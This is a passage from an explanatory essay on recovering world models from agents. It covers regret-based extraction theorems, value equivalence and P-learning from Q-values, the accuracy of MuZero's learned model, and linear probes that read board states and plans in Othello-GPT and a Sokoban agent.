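where n is now the number of attempts. The constants t and c depend on which bets one treats as too close to call. If those are the bets where each side has between a 25% and a 75% chance, t is about 1.73 and c is about 0.67. An average regret of 0.05 then adds 0.075 to the error. Unlike in the original theorem, longer goals can't remove this part. The constant c is never larger than 1, so the guarantee never gets below δ̄ itself.

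Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, also let the agent fail some tasks outright. Their theorem recovers transition probabilities only for actions that an agent can use reliably, which they call affordances. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block, but not for one across the room. For example, if an agent's regret exceeds 0.1 on at most 5% of tasks, at a depth of 100, the chance that a given estimate is off by more than about 0.105 is below 3%.

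This is a more realistic description of competence, since nobody expects a robot to know the effects of actions it can't perform. But Khetarpal and colleagues assume that failures on different tasks are independent. A robot that is wrong about the ice at k = 3 will probably also be wrong at k = 4, and such errors would not average out.

In their experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues queried a language model directly and did not recover a model from an agent's choices. They asked the language model to list the feasible actions in simulated block-moving tasks and predict the results, and compared this with predicting the results of all actions. With three blocks, the search limited to feasible actions found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average, while the unrestricted search found none in its four simulations. These results, averaged over four runs, support the view that partial models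 are useful for planning.

### Agents that can't see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens if part of the state is hidden. Cifuentes proves that the recovery still works, even for an agent that sees nothing.

Suppose a blind robot in the maze is given the goal with ten attempts. After its first move, it can wander at random. Eventually it will have gone east from B ten times, and somebody who can see the maze could count how often it reached C. Because the goal has no deadline, wandering is as good as walking straight there. The robot only needs to know which first move to make, and for that it needs the 0.3. Cifuentes points out that the robot may achieve its goal without ever finding out, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The result does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true squares, because a robot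 that observes the same thing everywhere could then be optimal without knowing anything about the maze.

In Nayebi's setup, the agent bets on whether a certain event will appear in its observations if it takes a fixed sequence of actions. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such yes-or-no bets don't in general determine the probabilities of these events. In the counterexample, the agent sees 0 forever with some probability r above a half, and otherwise sees 1 forever. The best strategy is always to assume it will see 0, so an agent that bets perfectly makes the same choices whether r is 0.6 or 0.9.

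In the ice example, the robot could make ten independent attempts, which turned one unknown probability into a series of bets with different odds. But in the counterexample, a hidden variable determines everything at the start, so repeating the observation adds no information.

Nayebi's solution is to bring in the known odds from outside, as with the robot that could take t points for certain instead of trying the ice. The agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins with probability λ. With ten tickets at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent with r = 0.6 prefers the event to six of them, and with r = 0.9 to nine. The estimate is simply the fraction of tickets it turns down. For K tickets and an average regret of δ̄, Nayebi proves that

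mean squared error ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten tickets and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05, but an average regret of only 1% raises that bound to 0.15. A single ticket at 0.5 is equivalent to the yes-or-no bet. The bound is then 0.5, and the observer learns only whether the event is more likely than not.

The observer learns the probabilities of particular observations after a particular history, but not a transition function over the hidden states. Nayebi recovers a general rule for updating the predictions, but only in environments where a finite set of predictions linearly determines all the others.

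Another of Nayebi's theorems shows that a low-regret agent's memory must distinguish between two histories if the best bets after them are opposite, each by a clear margin. If the memory were the same after both, the agent would lose on one of them. The theorem therefore constrains the agent's internal state, but it doesn't specify how the memory stores the difference.

### Changing the environment instead of the goal

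Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), where the goal stays the same and the environment changes. As Richens and colleagues summarize it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, one that also represents which variables influence which.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* lists two assumptions behind this. The first is that no single decision is best in every version of the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore the changes. The second is that the agent's decision affects its reward only directly, not through other variables. The summary describes this as a major restriction. It rules out most of what a maze robot does, because the robot's moves affect its reward through the squares they lead to.

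Adapting to new environments can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. For example, the state of a building might record whether there is smoke and whether the alarm is ringing, and the two might always change together. An agent can plan using the transition function, which gives the probability of each combination after each action. But these probabilities may be the same whether smoke sets off the alarm or the alarm produces smoke. If an electrician disconnects the alarm, only an agent that knows that smoke triggers it can tell that there may still be smoke. Richens and colleagues prove in this way that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing how variables that change at the same moment affect each other.

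People often want to know what would have happened if they had acted differently, but even a perfect extracted transition function isn't always enough to work this out. Nayebi gives an example with two buttons and a hidden coin, which we can picture as controlling a lamp. In one machine, the lamp lights up if the coin shows heads, whichever button somebody presses. In another, only the right button works on heads and only the left on tails. The transition probabilities are identical, because in both machines each button lights the lamp half the time. But if somebody presses the left button and the lamp lights up, the right button would also have worked in the first machine and wouldn't have in the second.

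### Are the goals just prediction questions?

The goals in the proof look like prediction questions. Apart from the walking, a robot given the goal with k = 3 has to predict whether the ice will hold at most three times in ten or more than three, and it answers by going east or west. A sceptic could say that an agent competent at such goals is by definition good at answering prediction questions, so it is unsurprising that an observer can extract predictions from it.

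The later papers make this objection harder to dismiss. Nayebi describes the goals as "action-conditioned prediction tasks", and in the version with hidden states, the agent places its bet through a separate report that doesn't affect the environment. Cifuentes observes that the goals used for hidden states involve nothing about the world except the one probability. The agent only has to understand the arithmetic of which outcome is more likely when it moves at random.

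Richens and colleagues also address a related objection, that no real agent could handle every goal up to depth n, as their theorem assumes. Their proof needs only a small set of simple either-or goals, about n for each transition, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would also work. The agent can therefore be much less capable than the theorem assumes. This doesn't answer the sceptic, because every goal in the small set is a bet.

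A better defence is that ordinary tasks also involve bets. The maintenance robot must weigh its chance of fixing the machine against its chance of finding an engineer. If it chooses well whether the repair is easy or hard and the engineer is near or far, it is making the same kind of comparison. However, an observer still needs to know one of the two probabilities to estimate the other, and everyday tasks only occasionally provide one.

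The goals in the proof are also unusual because they force the agent to commit on its first move. A robot that arrives in the maze knowing nothing, tries the ice a few times, and then plans its route is very capable by ordinary standards, perhaps more so than one that has memorized a single maze. But it would do badly on the bets, because it has to choose before it can experiment.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't learn to generalize to long tasks without learning a world model. I would emphasize the condition more than they do. Their conclusion follows if "generalize" includes being good at these bets, or at some other set of tasks that determines the probabilities. It is an empirical question whether agents trained on useful work become good at the bets as a side effect, and we can't answer it with an experiment on agents that already had explicit models.

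However one reads the word, the theorem implies that if an environment's dynamics are too complicated for anything to learn, no agent of any design can meet the competence standard for deep goals there. Richens and colleagues see this as a limit on how capable an agent can become without further learning while it operates.

### What the theorem leaves open about the agent itself

The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, and the robot that only looked up its moves in a printout didn't use one. In the ice example, the printout would list eleven answers, three west and eight east, and the observer's algorithm would turn these counts into a probability.

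The agent needs a policy that contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct the model. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easy to misread on this point.

The theorem doesn't show where the model is stored. Richens and colleagues argue that it must be encoded in the network's activations, because the policy is a function of them. That is true of the activations across many runs. But on any single run the network only has to produce one first move, which takes one bit, and its activations need not contain anything else about the ice. The observer gets the estimate only by comparing first moves from several runs. The network's weights might store the probability as a single quantity that it looks up each time, or as eleven unrelated habits. If the agent consults an external simulator before it moves, its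 choices determine the model just as well, even though the model isn't in the network.

A network might also represent the ice accurately but plan so badly that it fails most of the goals. The algorithm is then not guaranteed to recover that representation, though Richens and colleagues accept that a probe trained on the activations may succeed.

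## Recovering dynamics from an agent's value estimates

The maze robot's moves toward C give no information about how often the ice holds, but many agents also assign a number to each move. Q-learning, a standard way of training agents by reward, produces an estimate of the total future reward for every action in every state, called a Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. An observer who can read the Q-values learns how much better the agent rates one move than another, and that difference often depends on how likely each outcome is.

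Suppose the robot earns one point for arriving at C, and every turn of delay multiplies the worth of that point by 0.9. This number is the discount factor, written γ. Landing on C is then worth 1, landing one move away from C is worth 0.9, and landing two moves away is worth 0.81. Going east from B leads to C with probability p and otherwise to E, which is two moves from C, so

Q(B, east) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.81

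In the betting example, the ice held 30% of the time, and its Q-value is 0.867. An observer who knows this value and knows that the robot can only end up at C or E can solve for p and get 0.3.

### Value equivalence

This works only because C and E are worth different amounts. Suppose the robot's goal is A instead. It can get there in two moves from either C (through B) or E (through D), so both squares are worth 0.81, and going east from B has a Q-value of 0.81 whether or not the ice holds. A world model in which the ice always holds and one in which it never holds therefore imply the same Q-values and the same best moves.

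Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such models value equivalent. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which is one step of a planner's arithmetic. It takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state. For each state, it returns the expected reward from the policy's next action plus the discounted number at the state where that action leads:

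T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s')]

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if this arithmetic gives the same results in both models for every policy and function in the sets. A planner that does only this arithmetic, with only those policies and functions, can use either model.

Grimm and colleagues regard this as an advantage for people who build agents, because a small network can leave out everything that doesn't affect the planner's results. But it is a serious problem for people who want to extract a predictor. A robot that only ever heads for A could perform just as well with a completely wrong model of the ice.

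The ambiguity shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. A model of the maze has 144 entries, one for each combination of square, move and next square. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per square. Four policies, no two of which make the same move in any square, and six linearly independent functions give 144 equations. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model satisfies them all.

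### Solving for the world instead of the values

Q-learning takes the environment as fixed and adjusts the Q-values until they are consistent with it. P-learning, which Alistair Letcher and colleagues introduce in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, takes the Q-values as fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until the Bellman equation holds:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s'|s,a) M(s', g), where M(s', g) = r(s', g) + γ V(s', g)

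The sum runs over all possible next states s'. M(s', g) is the reward at s' under goal g plus the discounted value V of continuing from there. The observer calculates V from the agent's Q-values and policy, so P is the only unknown. With several goals, the equations for one state and action form a linear system, MP = Q, in which M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state.

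For going east from B, with the goals A and D, the system looks like this:

| Goal | Worth of landing on C | Worth of landing on E | Q-value of going east |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.8487 |

The row for A implies only that the two probabilities add up to 1. In the row for D, the squares differ, because E is one move from D and C is three. If q is the probability of sliding to E, then

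q = (0.8487 − 0.729) / (0.9 − 0.729) = 0.1197 / 0.171 = 0.7

So the ice holds with probability 0.3.

P-learning gets to this answer in small steps. It starts from a guess P₀, calculates the Q-values that the guess implies, and corrects the guess in proportion to the error:

P_new = P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

Here α is a small step size. In large environments, the observer represents P with a neural network and trains it to reduce the same error.

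Whether there is a single answer depends on the rank of M, the number of its rows that are linearly independent. If the rank equals the number of possible next states, only one P solves the system. With the goal A alone, there are two unknowns and one row. Letcher and colleagues prove that the procedure then converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix, and I is the identity matrix. The first term contains what the Q-values determine. The second contains whatever is left of the initial guess, and it disappears only when the columns of M are independent. In the maze with the goal A, an observer who starts by guessing that the ice holds half the time ends up with a half, and one who starts with 90% ends up with 90%. Either observer could mistake this for something the robot had learned.

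The basic update can also produce numbers that aren't valid probabilities. With the goal D alone, and starting from a guess of one half for each square, it ends at 0.519 for C and 0.523 for E, which add up to more than 1. Letcher and colleagues therefore describe versions that allow only valid probabilities. With that restriction, the goal D is enough to recover 0.3 and 0.7.

They suggest reading the result as the agent's beliefs, meaning the world in which its estimates would be consistent with one another. But they also prove that if there are at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting model, including the arbitrary values from an untrained network. Finding a unique model is therefore no evidence that the agent knows anything, and the observer still has to compare the model with the real environment.

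Small errors in the Q-values can cause large errors in the estimate of q. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the Q-value shifts the estimate by about 0.06. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, landing on E is worth 0.99 and landing on C is worth 0.970, and the same error shifts the estimate by about 0.5.

### How many goals are enough

Letcher and colleagues work out how many goals guarantee a unique model if the Q-values are exact.

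| Environment | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Finite, no chance | 1 |
| Finite, at most N outcomes per action, and the observer knows which | N − 1 |
| Finite, at most N outcomes per action, and the observer doesn't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Finite, no restriction on outcomes | as many as there are states |
| Continuous, no chance | a finite number if rewards fade smoothly with distance; goals covering the whole state space if rewards are all-or-nothing |
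| Continuous, with chance | infinitely many, and the agent must follow the same policy for all of them |

The figures for finite environments hold for almost every reward function. The ice has two known outcomes, so one goal should be enough. Goal C was enough, but goal A is an exception because of the tie between C and E. Such ties are common in a maze where only one square gives a reward. Letcher and colleagues show that adding a small random amount to every state's reward almost certainly removes them.

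If the environment is deterministic, the observer doesn't need to solve any equations and can simply look for the state whose value matches the Q-value of a move. Jacob Adamczyk had proposed a similar method in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025), which calculates the next state's value as (Q − r)/γ and then looks up which state has that value. The look-up requires different states to have clearly different values, and Letcher and colleagues object that this rarely holds in practice.

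Q-values for only one goal are not generally enough to recover the dynamics, even if an observer has them for many policies and discount factors. Suppose a robot goes through a door that leads at random to one of three rooms, which give 1, 2 and 3 points per turn. Once inside a room, it can never leave. If each room is equally likely, the average is 2 points per turn. The average is also 2 if the door never leads to the 2-point room and the other two are equally likely. Every policy and discount factor therefore gives the same Q-values in both cases. Q-values for a second goal that gave points only in the 2-point room would distinguish them.

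An earlier method, described in *World Value Functions* (2022), infers transition probabilities by solving the Bellman equations for an agent with a value function for every goal. When the learned values were some way from optimal, the researchers could still recover the dynamics by considering only neighbouring squares as possible next states. Planning with the inferred model at the start of training did harm, because the values were still wrong.

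### FourRooms

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning first on FourRooms, a grid maze with 68 open squares in four rooms. They trained ten agents for each setting and extracted a world model from each agent's Q-values. They used each model to plan for two tasks that the agent had never trained on, including reaching a square while avoiding another that ends the run without a reward.

| Version of the maze | Training goals | Score when planning with the extracted model |
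|---|---|---|
| Moves always work | 1 | optimal |
| Wind turns half of all moves to the left or right | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Four squares teleport the robot to a random place in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

The extracted model had no errors in the maze without chance, where Letcher and colleagues had added random amounts to the rewards to rule out ties. In the windy maze, they told the decoder that a move can only lead to an adjoining square or leave the robot where it is. This reduces the possible next squares from 68 to five, for which the theorem requires four goals. The result for the teleporting maze is more surprising because the guarantee there requires 68 goals, though it has to cover the worst case and only four squares in this maze involve chance.

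The calculation took less than a second for the whole maze. Reconstructing the same maze from choices alone would take about 110,000 specially designed bets, even with a binary search.

### A robot arm and a car in a valley

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose state consists of two angles and two speeds. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four goals, each requiring the fingertip to be close to a certain point. This is far too few for the theory's guarantee for all-or-nothing rewards, which requires goals everywhere in the state space. The agents' Q-values were also poor, with a normalised error of 0.57. Even so, the extracted model had a normalised error of only 0.00012.

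One likely reason is that P-learning compares the agent's estimates only with each other. If the maze robot's estimates for C, E and the move that leads to them were all 10% too low, the equation for the goal D would still give 0.7. Q-learning tends to make estimates consistent in this way because it adjusts each one toward the estimate for the next state.

The decoder may also have started close to the right answer. Letcher and colleagues built it to predict the change from the current state, and it initially predicted almost no change. An arm hardly moves in a single time step, so a model in which it never moves might also have a small error. Planning is a better test because such a model would be useless for planning.

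The extracted model did well on this test. Letcher and colleagues computed policies entirely inside it and then ran them in the real simulation, where they scored close to the best possible on three new goals:

- putting the fingertip twice as far out as any training goal;
- bringing the joints to particular angles;
- making both joints turn at a particular speed.

The last result is the most impressive because no training goal involved speed, and the target speed was twice the highest speed in the data used to fit the model. The Q-values can contain information about speed because the time the fingertip takes to arrive depends on how fast the joints are already turning. Letcher and colleagues hypothesize that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode accurate dynamics for all the variables that affect them.

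The agent had no way to pursue a goal about speed. The observer did the planning, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent ever used its Q-values as a model.

In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Four goals about position were again enough for planning toward new goals, including reaching a certain speed and reaching the top without going too fast. The extracted model's normalised error was 0.0067, which is hard to interpret because the car moves at most 0.07 units per step on a track 1.8 units long. If the error is relative to the spread of the car's positions, a model that predicted no movement would have an error of about 0.006 on position.

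Letcher and colleagues also trained an agent on four goals about speed. The model extracted from this agent was about 42 times closer to the one extracted from the position-trained agent than either was to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But both models came from the same kind of decoder with the same starting guess, which could also explain their shared errors.

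To find out whether better agents contain better models, Letcher and colleagues trained 420 Reacher agents with 42 network sizes. Network sizes that earned more reward yielded more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and accuracy. The correlation between performance and success on the new goals was 0.95. Both correlations come from one task and one training method. Larger networks may have fitted the Q-values better, which would improve both the agent and the model extracted from it. The correlations provide little evidence about whether an agent of a different design that performed equally well would contain a good model.

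### What the observer needs to know

P-learning requires the reward function for each goal. Suppose an observer reads the Q-value of 0.867 for goal C but mistakenly believes reaching C earns 0.9 points instead of 1. The observer would calculate that the ice holds 63% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. Developers usually know which rewards they used, but outsiders may not.

The theory also assumes that the agent sees the complete state. The agent must have Q-values too, which many agents lack because their developers trained a policy directly. For those agents, an observer would have to rely on their choices or look for a model in their activations. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

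### How accurate is MuZero's model?

P-learning constructs a model from an agent that wasn't designed to have one, whereas MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, was designed to learn a model. One network encodes the current position as a list of numbers, called the latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. A third network estimates the value of a latent state and suggests promising moves. Before each move, MuZero uses the dynamics network to search through possible sequences of actions.

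An observer who wants MuZero's predictor therefore knows where to find it. But MuZero's developers trained it to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, not the next position. Grimm and colleagues cite MuZero as a successful application of value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the connection more precise by proving that a simplified version of MuZero's training error limits how far its model can be from value equivalence.

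He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether the model is accurate even in this limited sense. They trained 80 agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They had the learned models predict the total reward for sequences of actions and compared their predictions with the true totals.

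For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost perfect over a step or two and got worse over longer sequences. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task) from a sample of states, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later.

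This limits how much the agent can gain from planning. MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves that its policy network rates highly. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, the search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it had some success, but much less than the same search with the true dynamics. They conclude that the guidance both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate. They speculate that the model's main benefit may be to help the network represent values and policies.

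This is the wrong kind of predictor for asking what would happen if the agent did something unusual. It is least reliable for the actions the agent avoids, and people would often want to ask about those.

The MuZero agents, which have an explicit model, did worse here than the Reacher agents, which have none. The difference in accuracy may come from the agents' experience rather than their design, because their tasks and training also differed. The Reacher agents had four goals and took random actions at least a tenth of the time throughout training, while each MuZero agent had one goal and learned mostly from what its own policy did.

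In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns a latent state back into a picture of the board or screen. In Go and Gomoku (a game of five in a row), the decoded boards were accurate for several moves ahead and blurry after twenty. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball or the ghosts soon blurred or disappeared. The pictures were also worse for unfamiliar positions and for illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point.

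These pictures probably make MuZero's model look better than it normally is. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, which rewarded the network for keeping visual details that an ordinary MuZero could discard. Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on how well the program played.

They also suggest why MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model. The search averages its value estimates over many imagined positions, and in Go some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. More search kept improving play in both board games. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search went beyond thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors built up faster than averaging could remove them.

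Chance causes a further problem for MuZero's training method. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) considers versions of MuZero whose models draw the next state at random. Suppose such a model describes the ice perfectly, but on one attempt the real robot slides to E while the model draws C. The training method counts this mismatch as an error and pulls the values of C and E closer together, although the two squares are worth different amounts. The agent can therefore learn the wrong values even if its world model is perfect.

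## Reading states and planned futures from a network's activations

An agent's choices and Q-values reveal only information that affects them, but its network's activations may hold more. Researchers with access to the activations can look for that information directly. So far they have found board positions, planned moves and, in one agent, part of the rule for what a move does.

### Training a probe and testing it

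Suppose a ceiling camera sends pictures to the maze robot's network, and a researcher wants to know whether the network represents the robot's position. The researcher runs the network on a few thousand pictures, records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers x, and notes which square the robot was really in. A linear probe then learns a table of weights W that turns the activations into a probability for each square:

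P(square | x) = softmax(Wx)

Wx gives each square a score, a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures.

If a probe predicts the position accurately, the position can be recovered from the activations, but a probe could also have recovered it from the picture alone. Researchers therefore train another probe on the raw input, or on the activations of a copy of the network with random weights, and measure how much less accurate it is.

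Even a large gap doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, the researcher edits the activations and watches the robot's behaviour. Each row of W is a direction in activation space. If the robot is in E, adding the direction for F and subtracting the one for E changes the probe's output from E to F. The best move from F is north, so if the network relies on this encoding, the robot should now go north instead of east.

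This procedure tests for a state representation, but a similar one could test for a predictor. Suppose the two-move dry passage from B to C is open, so the robot should choose the ice only if it holds more than half the time. If a researcher finds a direction that seems to encode the 80% success rate and lowers the encoded rate to 30%, the robot should switch to the passage. The best-known experiments look for something easier to define, such as the current state or the agent's own next moves.

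### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many tiles, and whether a move is legal can depend on discs several tiles away.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from a list of earlier moves, such as "E3, D3". They gave it neither the board nor the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 human championship games.

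The version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that opened with C4, a quarter of all possible games. It still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Besides linear probes, they used two-layer probes, which can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's layers.

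| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probes did far better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so most of their accuracy came from something the networks had learned.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a single disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, and let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit in every later layer, because the next layer partly restored the original disc. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every legal move missed and every illegal move predicted as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position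 from 2.23 to 0.22.

In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. This is the stronger result because the network must have worked out the legal moves at least largely from the edited board, not from a similar list of moves in its training data.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it is black or white. The linear probes, whose failure had suggested that the network stores the board in a complicated form, had been trained to predict the wrong quantity.

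A linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, even if both are easy to read. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A linear probe can still recognize empty tiles. On average over a whole game, about half of the tiles are empty, so a probe that recognized all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0% accuracy for the best linear colour probe.

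Their linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%, slightly better than the 98.7% of the two-layer colour probe. Edits also became much simpler. To turn one of your discs into one of mine, they added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations of each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 0.12 for the step-by-step method and 2.72 with no edit. (They counted errors slightly differently from Li and colleagues.)

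A simple probe is more convincing because it can do less of the modelling itself. The two-layer probe could compute products such as m × t, while the linear probe could only read what was already in the activations.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Asking for two moves in a row raised the error rate to about 3% to 6%.

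Yuan and Søgaard compared these models with each other instead of training board probes on them. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the two then matched. GPT-2 and BART, for example, reached a similarity of 93% on random games. They regard this as much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but it seems weaker to me. Two networks could match closely because both encode how many moves the players have made, or which tiles are occupied. Each model in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and models with that much training still made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time on random games. The result is good evidence that different networks encode Othello games similarly, but it doesn't identify what they encode.

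### How much of a predictor this is

Othello-GPT is not an agent in the sense used here. Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves in random games, which contained no strategy to learn, and never rewarded it for winning. The probes recover the state of the board after the moves played so far, but not what any other move would do.

Nanda and colleagues came closer with another probe, trained to report which discs the latest move had flipped, which reached an F1 score of 97. (F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and 100 is perfect.) Editing this feature also changed the predicted moves, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per position. The flipped discs are the difference between the old board and the new one, so the network represents the effect of an action, but only of the action just taken.

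An observer could still use Othello-GPT to predict the effects of other moves by adding a move to the end of the list, running the network again, and reading the new board with the probe. Together, the network and the probe would simulate Othello. This is possible because the network has to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Being able to do this doesn't show that the network works out a move's effects before the move appears on the list.

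For an agent that sees the whole board at every step, the interesting question is whether its activations contain anything about the future. Finding the current state in them would be unsurprising, since the agent doesn't need to reconstruct it.

### A Sokoban agent's plans

Sokoban is a deterministic puzzle in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

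*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned Sokoban from reward alone, without a built-in world model or search procedure. Its network has three layers that run three times before every move, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 grid. Earlier research had found that such agents solve more puzzles when given extra time before their first move, which suggested that they might be planning.

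Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two facts about each square:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if ever;
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if ever.

Each probe had 160 weights and took as input only the 32 numbers for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw picture of the puzzle. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the grid, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. At the start of a puzzle, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows better predicted what it would later do.

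To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route and an arrow direction to the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The control edits used random directions of a similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe direction | Agent's path, random direction | Box's path, probe direction | Box's path, random direction |
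|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though their results varied widely between directions. The probe directions worked much better in most cases. The edits also changed the rest of the decoded plan, as expected if the agent had replanned around a blocked route.

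These puzzles were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult puzzles with a network of the same design. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86 and predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Edits based on the probe changed the box's direction as intended 49% of the time, or 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three other directions worked. Some of the failures were sensible, since the agent resisted edits that would have left a box permanently stuck.

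In contrast, edits based on the probe for the agent's own steps worked only 7% of the time on average, even though the probe had an F1 score of 72. Bush and colleagues' edits had worked over 90% of the time with a similar probe. The edits probably failed so often because most steps in a hard puzzle serve to push a box, so the plan for the box determines where the agent goes. A probe can predict such steps accurately from activations that have little effect on them.

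### What the plans leave out

A decoded Sokoban plan describes both what the agent will do and what will happen as a result. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, it describes the agent and the environment running together. If the plan shows the agent pushing a box right twice and then down, an observer learns where the box will end up, but not what would happen if somebody pushed it left.

Plans also look more like forecasts in Sokoban than they would elsewhere, because nothing happens by chance and anyone who knows the starting position and the pushes can work out the result. In the maze, a probe might correctly read the plan "east, east" from the activations of a robot in A, but this would not show that the plan fails one time in five.

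But to make a plan that works, the agent has to account for what its moves do. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looks for this information in the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how activations change from one round to the next.

Taufeeque and colleagues first showed that one can read the plan without a probe. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, high numbers trace a planned path. For example, a channel for pushing right has high numbers on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. When they erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

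The weights between these channels extend a plan one square at a time. If the channel for pushing right is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, because the box will be there after the push. Other weights connect channels for different directions, so a path can turn, and others trace the path backward from the target. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values that stop a path from running through them. These values then spread back along the path and erase it, so a different route can replace it.

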